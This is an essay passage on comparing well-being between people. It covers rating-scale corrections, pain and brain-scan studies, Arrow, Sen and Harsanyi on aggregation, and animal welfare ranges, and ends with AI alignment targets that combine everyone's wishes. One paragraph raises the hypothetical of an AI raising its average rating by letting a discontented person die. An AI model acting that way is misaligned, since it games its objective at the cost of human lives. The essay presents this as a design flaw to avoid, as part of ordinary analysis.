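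Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati praised the method in The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), a public evaluation that describes the paper as an interim version. As The Unjournal explains, the method estimates a "shifter", which captures where someone centres the scale, and a "stretcher", which captures how widely they spread their answers. Suppose Ann rates three circles 2, 5 and 8 for darkness, and Ben rates the same circles 4, 5 and 6. One of his points represents the same difference in darkness as three of hers. If they use the happiness scale in the same way, a policy that raises Ann's happiness by two points and Ben's by one benefits Ben more, because his one point equals three of hers.

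This is an exchange rate based on evidence about Ann and Ben. It corrects for differences in how they turn experiences into numbers, but not for differences in the experiences themselves.

Some respondents use only a few favourite numbers, so their answers need a different correction. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that education, and to a lesser extent income, predicts who does this. The habit makes education seem to do little for life satisfaction, or even to lower it, and makes the benefit of extra income seem smaller than it is.

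The Happier Lives Institute reports that earlier corrections have generally been too small to turn an apparent benefit into a harm. That is reassuring if we want to know whether a policy helps, but even a modest correction could change which of two helpful policies appears to help more.

### Matching pain to sound

People may use the same label, such as "very strong", for pains of different strengths. Someone who has had kidney stones may keep the top of the scale for a pain that her neighbour has never imagined. If they both describe their headaches as "moderate", hers may be worse.

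The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk had people compare the strength of sensations across different senses instead of rating them with words or numbers. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a headache, and each turns a dial until a tone seems as loud as the headache is painful. If Ann stops at 70 decibels and Ben at 90, Ben's headache is worse, provided that a given tone sounds equally loud to both of them.

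The method compares people's pains by assuming that their hearing is the same. Bartoshuk mostly compared groups, so she only had to assume that the groups' hearing was the same on average. Some people taste certain bitter compounds far more strongly than others do, and there is no obvious reason why their hearing should differ too. If they match the same bitter drink to a louder sound on average than other people do, we have good reason to think it tastes stronger to them.

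The assumption is harder to defend for two individuals. Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022) played the same 90-decibel sound to 97 people, who rated its intensity anywhere from 0 to nearly 8 out of 10 (*Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity and underlying fMRI brain activation*). Some of that spread may come from how people use numbers, but the ratings also correlated with responses in hearing areas of the brain. Dull hearing may therefore be why Ben needs 90 decibels to match his headache.

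Matching also can't detect a difference that affects every sense equally, because the tone would seem stronger to Ben by the same factor as the pain.

Bartoshuk also helped to develop a labelled scale whose top is the strongest sensation imaginable of any kind, not just the strongest pain. *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with "weak" at 0.061, "moderate" at 0.172, "strong" at 0.354 and the top at 1. The uneven spacing is meant to make ratios meaningful, so that a strong sensation is about twice as intense as a moderate one. Zhang and colleagues say the scale does seem to work this way, whereas a 4 on the ordinary 0 to 10 scale may not be twice as painful as a 2. But the top still depends on what each person can imagine.

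### Can a brain scan compare two people's pain?

If people differ only in how they use numbers to rate pain, the same burn shouldn't produce a stronger brain response in those who call it agony. In 2003, Robert Coghill and colleagues tested this on 17 volunteers using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Macmillan's textbook figure *The Brain in Pain* shows that during painful stimulation, highly sensitive people had more activity than insensitive people in the anterior cingulate cortex and the primary somatosensory areas, which usually respond to pain. But the main comparison included only six people from each group.

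In 2013, Tor Wager and colleagues developed the neurologic pain signature, a single score calculated from the pattern of activity across the brain. In four studies with 114 people, it distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth more than 90% of the time. A score can be very good at detecting increases in Ann's pain and still be useless for comparing her pain with Ben's.

Hoeppli and colleagues, with Coghill as the senior author, tried to confirm the 2003 result in 101 people. Each person rated the pain of a 48 °C surface on their skin. The ratings ranged from 0.07 to 10 and averaged 3.92. The heat produced a strong response in typical pain areas of the brain, and everyone showed the pain signature, but people who reported more pain did not have stronger responses. The correlation between signature scores and ratings was 0.002, and a model trained on the study's own scans did little better.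 The researchers found the same result for painful cold in 73 people.

The scanner could detect much smaller differences within each person. The same participants' brains responded more strongly to 48 °C than to 47 °C, and the signature also detected that difference.

*Interindividual differences in pain can be explained by fMRI, sociodemographic, and psychological factors* (Gim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed these scans and also found no significant link, but it found a weak one in its own sample of 124 people, who received heat of 47.5 °C. Goltermann and Büchel (2024) tested the pain signature in six studies and found a significant relationship with pain ratings in only one.

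Sample size may explain much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues combined six datasets with 1,046 participants. In the largest analysis, 399 people received identical laser pulses on the back of the left hand. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on about half of these people and tested it on the rest. When they trained it on only about 100 people, it explained about 6 per cent of the differences in ratings, much as Gim and colleagues' model did. It became reliable only in samples of more than 150.

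| Study | People tested | Brain measure | Correlation with ratings | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeppli and colleagues | 101 | Pain signature | 0.002 | about 0% |
| Hoeppli and colleagues | 101 | Model trained on the study's scans | 0.13 (not significant) | about 2% |
| Gim and colleagues | 124 | Pain signature | 0.20 | about 4% |
| Gim and colleagues | 124 | Model trained on the study's scans | 0.25 | about 6% |
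| Zhang and colleagues | 200 | Model trained on 199 other people | 0.50 | about 24% |

Zhang and colleagues' model also predicted ratings of other kinds of pain in other countries, though usually less well. The correlation was 0.32 for Gim and colleagues' participants. Adding questionnaires and tests of pain thresholds to the brain scans raised the variance explained in the main sample to 36 per cent.

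These results make it hard to believe that people's pain ratings differ only because they use numbers differently. Attention is one other possible explanation, since a laser pulse that grabs someone's attention more strongly might produce both a larger brain response and a higher rating. Zhang and colleagues found weaker links between brain responses and ratings for touch, sound and light than for pain, which counts against the idea that some people just rate everything highly, but they had no data on how strongly the stimuli grabbed each person's attention.

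### Which should we trust, the scan or the patient?

When the scans didn't match the ratings, Hoeppli and colleagues trusted the ratings. They argued that the differences in pain were real, partly because people who reported more pain also responded differently to small changes in temperature. The most sensitive group needed a smaller rise from 43 °C than the least sensitive group before their ratings went up, and a larger drop from 49 °C before they found the heat less unpleasant. The groups also didn't differ in anxiety, depression or other traits that might have biased their answers.

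That is decent evidence that the ratings reflect something in the nervous system. But fine discrimination doesn't show how strong a feeling is, as we saw with just noticeable differences, and the choice to trust the ratings points to a problem with every study of this kind. To show that a brain score measures pain, a researcher has to check it against what people report. Suppose Ann and Ben both answer 6, but Ben's pain is far worse. A model that predicts ratings perfectly will give them both 6, and the researcher will count both predictions as correct even though they miss the difference in pain.

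We could instead assume that equal responses in two brains mean equal pain, whatever the two people say. Unlike the structural matching of colours, which left out intensity, this gives us sizes to compare, but twice the response need not mean twice the pain. The same response may not even mean the same thing in two people. Kohoutová, Atlas and colleagues built separate models of pain for individuals from 13 datasets with 404 people, and used them to identify brain regions whose relationship with pain varies more from person to person. In AlphaGalileo's *Discovering the “Brain Fingerprints” of Chronic Pain*, a press release about a small study, the researcher Lee Jae-Joong says that each participant had a unique pattern of connections associated with pain. A model fitted to Ann's pattern might track her pain from week to week but fail to track Ben's.

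Every method so far has to hold something constant between people before it can compare anything else:

| Method | What it assumes people share |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected ratings | The same feelings at 0 and 10, and even steps between them |
| Vignettes | The same picture of an imaginary person's life |
| Calibration questions | The same perception of simple things, and the same habits in rating them as in rating feelings |
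| Comparing countries by the effects of income or health | The same benefit from the same improvement |
| Matching pain to sound | The same hearing, at least on average |
| Brain models trained on ratings | The same use of the pain scale |
| Comparing brain responses directly | The same pain from the same response |

The Happier Lives Institute plans to use several of its methods on the same people and check whether the results agree. This is a sensible test because the methods could go wrong for different reasons. If vignettes, circles and people's ratings of their own height all showed that Ben uses a compressed scale, it would be unreasonable to attribute that result to how he imagines John's life.

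But if all of Ben's experiences were a thousand times as strong as Ann's, his ratings, vignettes, circles and matching tones could all be the same as hers, so matching results would be no evidence against such a difference. A brain scan might show a difference, since whatever made his feelings stronger could also make his brain respond more strongly. But to recognise this as a difference in feeling and not just in blood flow, we would need to know how brain activity produces the intensity of feelings, and we couldn't learn that from either person's ratings.

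## What does adding up well-being require?

If nobody can reliably compare Ann's feelings with Ben's, a government could try to do without comparisons and work only from how each person ranks the options. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no acceptable rule can do this. He wanted a rule that meets four conditions when there are three or more options:

- It turns any set of individual rankings into one complete ranking that never goes round in circles.
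- If everyone prefers x to y, it puts x above y.
- How it ranks x and y depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of other options.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails the first because it can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Arrow had excluded comparisons between people from the start, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in Sen's Nobel lecture, 1999).

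Giving everyone cardinal utilities doesn't help by itself. Rescaling can turn Ann's scores of 10 and 0 for two options into 1 and 0.9, so the two scores alone don't show how strongly she prefers one to the other. A rule limited to those two scores can use only her ranking of the options. The zero-one and variance rules avoid the theorem's result by also using people's scores for other options. This violates the third condition and is why adding an option nobody would choose can change the winner.

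Sen reports that comparing people's levels of well-being is enough to make Arrow's other conditions consistent, even without information about the size of gains and losses.

### Which rules need which comparisons?

Sen's method is to ask which changes to the numbers would leave the available information as it was. A rule that relies only on that information must give the same verdict after any such change. Here are two options, judged by the total and by how well off the worst-off person is:

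| | Option A (Ann, Ben) | Option B (Ann, Ben) | Higher total | Better for the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 8, 1 | 4, 4 | A | B |
| Ten added to all Ben's numbers | 8, 11 | 4, 14 | A | A |
| Square root of everyone's numbers | 2.8, 1 | 2, 2 | B | B |

Adding ten to Ben's numbers preserves comparisons of units, and the total gives the same verdict as before, but the worst-off rule does not. Taking the square root of everyone's numbers preserves comparisons of levels, and then only the worst-off rule gives the same verdict. Adding up well-being therefore requires unit comparability, while a rule that favours the worst off requires level comparability.

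Some rules also need a zero. To count the people whose lives are worse than nothing, we need only know which side of zero each person is on. Prioritarians need much more, because they transform well-being before adding it up, for example by taking square roots, so that a gain adds more to the total when it goes to someone badly off. Suppose one option gives Ann 9 and Ben 0, and another gives them 4 each. The square roots add up to 3 and 4, so the equal option wins. If we add 16 to every number, the square roots add up to 9 and about 8.94, so the unequal option wins. A prioritarian therefore has to know where zero is, as well as how people's levels and units compare.

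Ordinary sums need a zero too if a policy affects who will exist; a shared unit is enough only for a fixed group. Three people at 5 have a total of 15, and two people at 7 have a total of 14. If we subtract 3 from everybody's number, the totals are 6 and 8, so the smaller population now has the higher total.

Even complete information about levels and units doesn't settle whether we should add up well-being. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 that, given such information, only two kinds of rule satisfy some further conditions, which include treating people alike and not always letting the best-off person have their way. One kind gives absolute priority to the worst off, and the other ranks options by their totals, except perhaps when totals are tied. Utilitarians need some other argument for ranking options by totals.

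### Harsanyi's argument for a sum

For a long time they hardly had one. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted. Harsanyi's 1955 article *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* contains the best-known attempt to fill the gap. Unlike his extended preferences, his aggregation theorem doesn't ask anyone to imagine being someone else. It has three premises:

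1. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
2. A planner, who ranks lotteries on behalf of society, does the same.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner. If somebody prefers one and nobody prefers the other, the planner prefers it too.

The conclusion is that the planner must rank options by a weighted sum,

W = w_Ann × u_Ann + w_Ben × u_Ben

with positive weights. Nothing in the premises mentions adding, so it is worth seeing where it comes from. Let W(a, b) be the planner's utility when Ann's utility is a and Ben's is b, and set W(0, 0) to zero. Suppose that options with all the utilities below are available.

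- A fair coin toss between (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives Ann an expected utility of 1 and Ben the same. Both are indifferent between the toss and having (1, 1) for certain, so the planner is too. Hence W(1, 1) = ½W(2, 0) + ½W(0, 2).
- A toss between (2, 0) and (0, 0) gives Ann an expected 1 and Ben 0, so W(1, 0) = ½W(2, 0). In the same way, W(0, 1) = ½W(0, 2).
- Putting these together, W(1, 1) = W(1, 0) + W(0, 1).

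The value of Ann's unit and Ben's unit together is the sum of their separate values. The same reasoning applied to other amounts gives the formula, where W(1, 0) is Ann's weight and W(0, 1) is Ben's.

Harsanyi's theorem gives us a reason to add people's utilities, but it doesn't determine how to weight them. A planner who counts Ben's unit a thousand times as much as Ann's satisfies all three premises, and so does a planner who counts it a thousandth as much. If we double Ben's utilities, a planner can halve his weight and rank the options as before.

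Sen also objected that the numbers in the sum may not measure well-being, since they come from choices between gambles and so may reflect caution about risk. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) answer by starting with a utilitarian observer, who adds up well-being itself. They show that if this observer also meets Harsanyi's conditions, the functions she adds up must represent people's preferences between gambles. Any other observer who meets the conditions must then use a weighted sum of the same functions. This brings the theorem close to utilitarianism, though they acknowledge they haven't shown that everyone's weight must be equal. Their answer also won't persuade people who think a good observer should be cautious about risks to people's well-being, since they will reject the starting point.

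John Broome took a more radical view of the weights. He held that saying one benefit counts for more than another just means that it would be better to bring it about, which is an ethical judgement, so ethical judgements help to fix the scale on which we measure people's good. The philosopher Nebel, who quotes Broome in an online comment, disagrees and prefers to think that there is some independent way to compare people. The disagreement matters for anyone who hopes to get the scale from a shared reality. If Broome is right, a planner can't first discover from the facts about Ann and Ben how much each of their units is worth and then decide what to do, because deciding what the units are worth is part of deciding what to do.

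### One set of outcomes for everybody

Harsanyi's theorem does depend in part on a shared world. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato states the theorem using a single set of alternatives, X, and everyone has preferences over lotteries on that set. When the planner compares (2, 0) with (0, 2), each pair must represent how one outcome affects both people.

In an online discussion, one writer assumed that there is a single net amount of utility shared among all the conscious beings in the universe. Another replied that adding two agents' utilities is a type error, like adding 12 metres to 3 kilograms. Part of the objection was the familiar point that multiplying an agent's utility function by any positive number leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. The critic also argued that a utility function exists only within a model of the world. On this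 view, Ann's preferences are about things in her model, and Ben's model may contain different things, with no way to translate between them.

Suppose Ann wants her ancestors' spirits to be at peace, and Ben doesn't believe in spirits. No outcome that Ben can describe has the feature Ann cares about. If they live in one world, we might avoid this problem by describing outcomes in terms of that world. Let w be a complete state of the world and m_Ann(w) the description of w in Ann's model, and likewise for Ben. Then u_Ann(m_Ann(w)) and u_Ben(m_Ben(w)) are both functions of w, so they are at least defined over the same things.

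This works for most of what people care about, since Ann's "rain" and Ben's "rain" apply to the same weather. It works badly for Ann's wish that the spirits be at peace. If there are no spirits, no state of the world makes her wish come true, and we would have to decide whether her believing that they are at peace, a proper funeral, or nothing at all counts as fulfilling it. A shared world removes much of the critic's difficulty only where people's concepts fit the world well enough.

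The first writer instead answered that he meant pleasant states of mind, not utility in the economist's sense. He suggested the pleasure of eating an apple for one minute as a unit. The second complaint no longer applies, because feelings are events in the world, not functions defined over someone's model of it. But Ann and Ben may enjoy the apple to different degrees, in which case each has a different unit.

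### One set of probabilities

Harsanyi's proof also requires everyone to agree on the coin's odds. If Ann and Ben each thought the coin would probably land in their own favor, they would both prefer the toss to (1, 1), and the first equation would fail.

People often disagree about probabilities, and for a war or a financial crisis decades away there may be no objective probability to agree on. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended expected utility theory to such cases by letting each person use their own probabilities. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, showed that when people's beliefs differ, the planner has to copy one person's preferences under weak versions of the third premise of Harsanyi's theorem and some technical restrictions. Under a stronger version of that premise, no planner can satisfy all the premises.

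A bet on the weather illustrates the problem. Ann thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 80 per cent, and Ben thinks it is 20 per cent.

| | Rain | Dry | Expected by that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +10 | −12 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = +5.6 |
| Ben | −12 | +10 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = +5.6 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | |

Ann and Ben both want to bet, so the planner must approve. But if she gives their utilities equal weight, the bet lowers the total by 2 whatever the weather. With other weights and beliefs she could approve this bet, but the same conflict would arise with a different bet unless she adopted one person's beliefs and utilities as her own.

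According to Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Mongin blamed the problem on "spurious unanimity". Ann and Ben agree about the bet only because their disagreement about the weather cancels out their opposed interests. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, concluded that a society needn't follow unanimous choices of this kind, and they applied the third premise only to choices that involve identical beliefs. The planner's utility function is then a weighted sum of people's utilities, as Harsanyi wanted, and her probabilities are a weighted average of theirs.

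That repair is sensible, but people can have identical beliefs for bad reasons. Suppose a key is in one of three drawers. Ann has looked in the top drawer and Ben in the bottom one, and both were empty. Each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the key is in the middle drawer, so both would accept a bet at good odds that it is somewhere else. If they told each other what they had seen, they would know it was in the middle. Pivato and Tchouante point out that the repaired premise still requires the planner to endorse such bets, and that averaging people's beliefs hides what they know between them. Here, the equal-weight average leaves a 25 per cent chance that the key is in the top drawer, which Ann knows is empty.

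Pivato and Tchouante's own solution uses events to which even people with very different beliefs assign nearly the same probabilities. Ann and Ben may disagree about tomorrow's temperature, but if their beliefs are reasonably smooth, they will both think its tenth decimal place is about equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9. The further along the decimal expansion we go, the more closely they agree. Henri Poincaré used the same idea to explain why people give a roulette wheel the probabilities they do without knowing how it was spun. Pivato and Tchouante apply the third premise only to choices that depend on events like these, and prove that the planner must still use a weighted sum of utilities. This restricted premise doesn't constrain her beliefs about rain or keys. She can base those on evidence, which seems right, because how likely rain is and how much Ben's well-being should count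 are separate questions.

So disagreement about the facts need not prevent adding up well-being, as long as Ann and Ben share a world with some events that are nearly random for both of them. But they still have no rate for converting units of Ann's well-being into units of Ben's.

### Rough rates of exchange

Adding up well-being may not require an exact common measure. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) complained that economists had considered only two extremes, comparing people's well-being fully or not at all, although many everyday judgements fit neither. He worked out a range of assumptions in between.

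Suppose a change would give Ann 10 units and cost Ben some of his, and that each of Ben's units is worth somewhere between half and twice as much as one of Ann's. The verdict depends on how much Ben loses:

| Ben's loss in his own units | Ben's loss in Ann's units | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 to 6 | Improvement at every rate |
| 7 | 3.5 to 14 | No verdict |
| 25 | 12.5 to 50 | Worse at every rate |

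The change is an improvement at every rate if Ben loses less than 5, and makes things worse at every rate if he loses more than 20. If he loses between 5 and 20, it is an improvement at some rates but not at others. If the range shrank to a single rate, we would have an ordinary sum. If it stretched from zero to infinity, we could approve only changes that harm nobody, as under the Pareto principle.

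The lack of a verdict differs from a tie. If a gain of 10 for Ann exactly balanced a loss of 7 for Ben, a gain of 11 for the same loss would be an improvement overall. But 11 is still within the range of 3.5 to 14, so there is no verdict.

In Sen's favourite example, the fire of Rome, we can be confident that Nero gained less than all the other Romans together lost, without matching anyone's utility exactly with anyone else's. If half a million people each lost as much as Nero gained, assuming everyone feels equally strongly, then their losses would still outweigh his gain five hundred to one even if he felt everything a thousand times as strongly as they did. Jevons's worry about hidden differences in susceptibility is much less damaging when so many people lose and only one gains.

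Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, thinks that in many questions of public policy, some people stand to gain far more than others would lose. His examples include moving wealth from the extremely rich to the desperately poor, paying for disaster relief, and quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. The Pareto principle can't settle any of these cases, since each policy leaves somebody worse off. He is probably right about these cases, though governments argue longest about cases where the gains and losses are closer.

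Sen's test can also be too strict for large groups. Suppose a thousand people like Ann each gain 10 and a thousand people like Ben each lose 7. The total gain is 10,000, but the total loss could be anywhere from 3,500 to 14,000, so the test gives no verdict. The loss reaches 14,000 only if all thousand losses count double. If each person's rate is independently half or double with equal probability, the total loss will almost certainly be close to 8,750, and the change is an improvement. Plant relied on the same kind of averaging for happiness surveys, and it fails in the same way if the people who lose tend to feel more strongly.

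### Where could the limits come from?

A range of half to twice is useful only if something supports it. Pivato suggests that people already compare different minds whenever they think about their own past or future. Someone who has recovered from depression can say she is happier now, even though her personality and desires have changed a great deal. Someone deciding whether to study, meditate or take an addictive drug is choosing between people she might become. If we can compare such different versions of ourselves, it would be odd if we couldn't make any comparisons with other people.

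He then shows how these local comparisons might be joined. Suppose each person can accurately compare minds similar to her own. Ann can compare herself with Cara, Cara can compare herself with Dev, and so on until we reach Ben. If the comparisons are consistent where they overlap, we can build one system that covers everybody.

Pivato's construction uses rankings, but a similar one might work for rates. If each link in the chain is accurate to within 5 per cent, the errors over fourteen links could compound to a factor of 1.05¹⁴, or about 2, so the true rate could be anywhere from about half to twice the estimate. With a hundred links the factor would be about 130, so chains are much more useful for comparing people separated by few links than by many. Each link also depends on what one person remembers or anticipates at one time. If everything had become ten times as vivid for Ann last year,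 she might remember her old feelings as ten times as vivid too.

### Chickens, pigs and shrimp

The ranges are far wider between species. In 2023, Bob Fischer and colleagues at Rethink Priorities published estimates of animals' welfare ranges. An animal's welfare range is the distance between the best and worst it can feel, and the human range is set at 1. They looked at behavioural and neurological traits that might be evidence of how strongly an animal feels, combined several models of how those traits matter, and adjusted the results for the chance that the animal feels nothing. The low and high figures below are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

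| Animal | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

The high figure for chickens is more than 400 times the low one, whereas the highest rate for Ben was only four times the lowest. We can still sometimes reach a verdict. Suppose a farming reform lowers one person's well-being by 1 per cent of the human range for a day, and spares each of 100 hens a pain that would lower its well-being by 10 per cent of a hen's range for the same day. The loss is 0.01. The gain is 100 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.02 at the low figure and 8.69 at the high one, so the reform is an improvement at either figure. With ten hens, the gain runs from 0.002 to 0.869, so whether the reform is an improvement depends on which figure we use. For shrimp the low figure is zero, so no number of shrimp would make the reform an improvement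 at both figures.

These intervals reflect disagreement among the models that Fischer and colleagues used. The intervals also depend on the assumption that well-being consists of pleasant and unpleasant feelings. If none of the models resembles the law that links brains to the intensity of feelings, the true figure could be outside the interval.

Withholding a verdict on the ten hens may seem perverse, since at the median the reform does 33 times as much good as harm. Fischer and colleagues' figures come with probabilities, so we could calculate an average instead of requiring an improvement at every rate. Averaging makes sense if there is a true rate that we don't know. But Pivato allowed that a ranking might be incomplete because there is no fact of the matter, and then there would be no true rate for the probabilities to describe.

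Averages also depend on whose unit of well-being we hold fixed. Suppose Ben's unit is equally likely to be worth half or twice as much as Ann's, and a change would give Ann 10 of her units and cost Ben 10 of his. In Ann's units, Ben's loss is either 5 or 20, which averages 12.5, so we should reject the change. In Ben's units, Ann's gain is either 20 or 5, which also averages 12.5, so we should accept it. The evidence is the same in both cases, so to choose between them we would have to say whether we are sure of Ann's intensity of feeling or Ben's.

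Fischer and colleagues hold the human range fixed. This has some merit, because humans know what human pain is like and can only guess at a hen's. But a person can know how much her own pain hurts without knowing where it falls on a scale that also includes hens.

### The separateness of persons

Even if we could settle the rate and Ann's gain of 10 were larger than Ben's loss of 3, many philosophers would deny that this justifies the change. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts a loss of 3 now for a gain of 10 later, and she gets the 10 herself. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", because utilitarians choose for a whole society as if it were one such person.

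The objection would stand even if Ann's and Ben's well-being could be compared in a shared unit. Robert Nozick's explanation was that Ben has only one life and receives no greater good to compensate him for what he gives up.

Utilitarians reply that Ann has only one life too. If Ben could block any change that made him worse off, he could block a tax that paid for Ann's surgery, and few of the critics want that. Rawls's own principles require the rich to make sacrifices without compensation. So a lack of compensation can't be enough to rule out making one person worse off to benefit another.

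Another objection to adding up well-being, that it requires treating people as interchangeable, seems mistaken. Suppose Ann and Ben have both swallowed poison, there is only enough antidote for one of them, and total well-being will be the same whoever gets it. A utilitarian might seem bound to be as indifferent as she would be between a twenty-pound note and two tens. Richard Yetter Chappell argues that she can instead regard Ann's well-being and Ben's as two separate goods that are equal in value, and so feel torn, and regret the death of whichever person she couldn't save. This seems right, because an exchange rate is just how much of one good is worth giving up for another. Art collectors can have an exchange rate between paintings without thinking that the paintings are all alike.

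Thomas Scanlon's case of the transmitter room is harder for utilitarians. Jones has had an accident at a television station, and the only way to spare him an hour of severe pain is to interrupt a football match that many people are enjoying. If his pain amounts to 10,000 units and each viewer would lose a hundredth of a unit, then interrupting the match lowers total well-being when more than a million people are watching. Scanlon thinks that the size of the audience is irrelevant, and that we should compare Jones's pain with what any one viewer would lose and therefore help Jones.

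Even this approach requires comparisons between people, but they can be much less precise than those a sum requires. A very rough rate of exchange is enough to judge that an hour of severe pain is worse than missing part of a match, whereas a utilitarian needs to know whether the pain is a million times worse.

Derek Parfit thought we could explain our sympathy for Jones without giving up addition. Jones is much worse off than the viewers, so perhaps we should give extra weight to what happens to him. But any finite weight only raises the number of viewers needed to outweigh him. Utilitarians may prefer to say that we can't trust our intuitions about very large numbers.

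Parfit also argued that refusing to add up small benefits can leave everyone worse off. Suppose we would always rather give one person an extra year of life than give any number of other people an extra minute each. In a community of 1,051,201 people, making this choice once for each person gives everyone an extra year. If we had chosen the minutes every time, everyone would have received 1,051,200 extra minutes, which is two years.

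A critic can accept the arithmetic and still resist the conclusion. When we make the choice for every member of the community, each person swaps one year for two within their own life, so nobody has to lose for the sake of anyone else. When we make it only once, one person goes without a year and gets a minute at most. Utilitarians answer that a minute for everyone does the same amount of good each time, so if the minutes are better over a million choices, they are better in one. But they reach this by dividing the total good by the number of choices, and the critic doesn't accept that benefits to different people can be added into a total.

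## What do AI alignment targets assume about comparison?

An alignment target is what an AI system is meant to pursue. Some proposed targets combine the wishes or the well-being of all people, and anyone who programs such a system has to decide how much one person's wishes or well-being count relative to another's. If the program adds people's utilities, it gives each person a weight, even if nobody chose the weights. Companies that train language models on human feedback already face a smaller version of this problem, because the people who give the feedback disagree.

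### Proposals to aim an AI at everyone

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, made an early proposal of this kind. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a helpful friend who knows this won't simply hand over box A. Yudkowsky's AI would similarly work out what everybody would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where these improved wishes agree.

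Yudkowsky wanted wishes to count for more when people hold them with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy, so he was not proposing a majority vote. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60 per cent. For the two groups to balance exactly, each person in the smaller group would have to count six times as much as each person in the larger one. His AI would therefore need to compare the strength of different people's emotions.

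Extrapolation might help with comparing people's feelings. Yudkowsky imagined that the AI could have a complete readout of Fred's brain. If some law links brain states to the intensity of feelings, a clever enough AI might discover it and work out how Fred's feelings compare with everyone else's. If there is no such law, Fred and everyone else could know all the facts and still have to decide how to weigh their feelings against one another.

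Yudkowsky declared the essay obsolete in its own text, two days after writing it. By then he thought his rules for balancing wishes belonged mostly in a description of a pleasant future, not in the AI's first program. He thought the first program should mainly determine what people would like to replace it with. This postpones many decisions, but people would disagree about the replacement too, so the first program still needs a way to combine their answers.

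In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) describes an AI that would learn a model of every person, show each modelled person a possible future, and ask for a rating between 0 and 1. It would then pursue the futures with the highest average ratings. Hibbard concedes that "no rigorous basis exists for simply adding numerical utility values". But he argues that an AI that can't combine people's values can serve only one person, who would then be a dictator. He compares setting the same limits on everyone's ratings to the principle of one person, one vote.

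That is a reasonable defence of the limits as a way to share influence, though they don't make influence equal. Someone who rates every future between 0.4 and 0.6 can move the total only a fifth as much as someone who uses the whole scale.

Hibbard also has to decide how to count people who die. Suppose three people would rate a future 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which averages 0.7. If the AI left dead people out of the calculation, it could raise the average to 0.9 by letting the third person die. Hibbard therefore gives the dead a rating of 0, so the third person's death would lower the average to 0.6. This removes the incentive to kill discontented people, but it also rates death the same as the worst future anyone can report, so a person facing endless agony cannot tell the AI that death would be better.

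He considers having the AI raise the lowest rating instead of the average, but thinks this is politically unrealistic. One inconsolable person could also keep the minimum low whatever the AI did. He prefers to transform the ratings before averaging them, so that raising a low rating counts for more than raising a high one. This prioritarian rule requires levels to be comparable between people. If Ben gives low ratings only because he rates strictly, the AI will treat him as badly off and give his interests extra weight.

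Both proposals start from human beings. Hibbard lets parents answer for young children, and suggests that the existing members of the group could agree on which new beings to admit. But a chicken can't rate a future from 0 to 1, so an AI that served all sentient beings would need something like Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges. At the high estimate for a chicken, the world's chickens would outweigh its people in many decisions. Leaving chickens out also makes a comparison, because it gives their feelings a weight of zero except where humans care about them.

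### Can utility theory supply the weights?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers who want an AI to maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities often appeal to Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. The theorem allows any positive weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a comparison between people "stands in need of further normative justification", and that utility theory alone can't provide it.

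They don't think comparison is hopeless. They think that if Ann avoids a little inconvenience by not wearing a mask and Ben becomes severely ill as a result, we should give Ben's preference more weight than hers. But this doesn't follow from the axioms of expected utility, which only require each person's own preferences to be consistent.

The objection succeeds against anyone who hopes to get the weights from the theorem. It is weaker against someone who believes there are facts about how strongly people feel. That person could take the exchange rates from those facts, and would need an ethical premise only to say that equal amounts of well-being should count equally. Robbins also thought such a premise necessary, and most utilitarians readily state it.

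Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have AI systems follow norms that people negotiate for each kind of system. Self-driving cars would obey the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would help its user without harming others. They expect people to agree on such norms more easily than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences, which seems right for traffic. Another of their examples is a copyright holder's veto over an AI that copies her stories. The veto rests on what she owns, so nobody has to measure how much she minds.

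But some of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' suggestions still require comparisons between people. They say that a developer might put all the weight on whoever objects most strongly when people disagree about whether a response is harmful. To find that person, the developer must compare the strength of different people's objections. Negotiated norms avoid comparison only where people can first agree on who is entitled to what.

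### Bob against eight billion people

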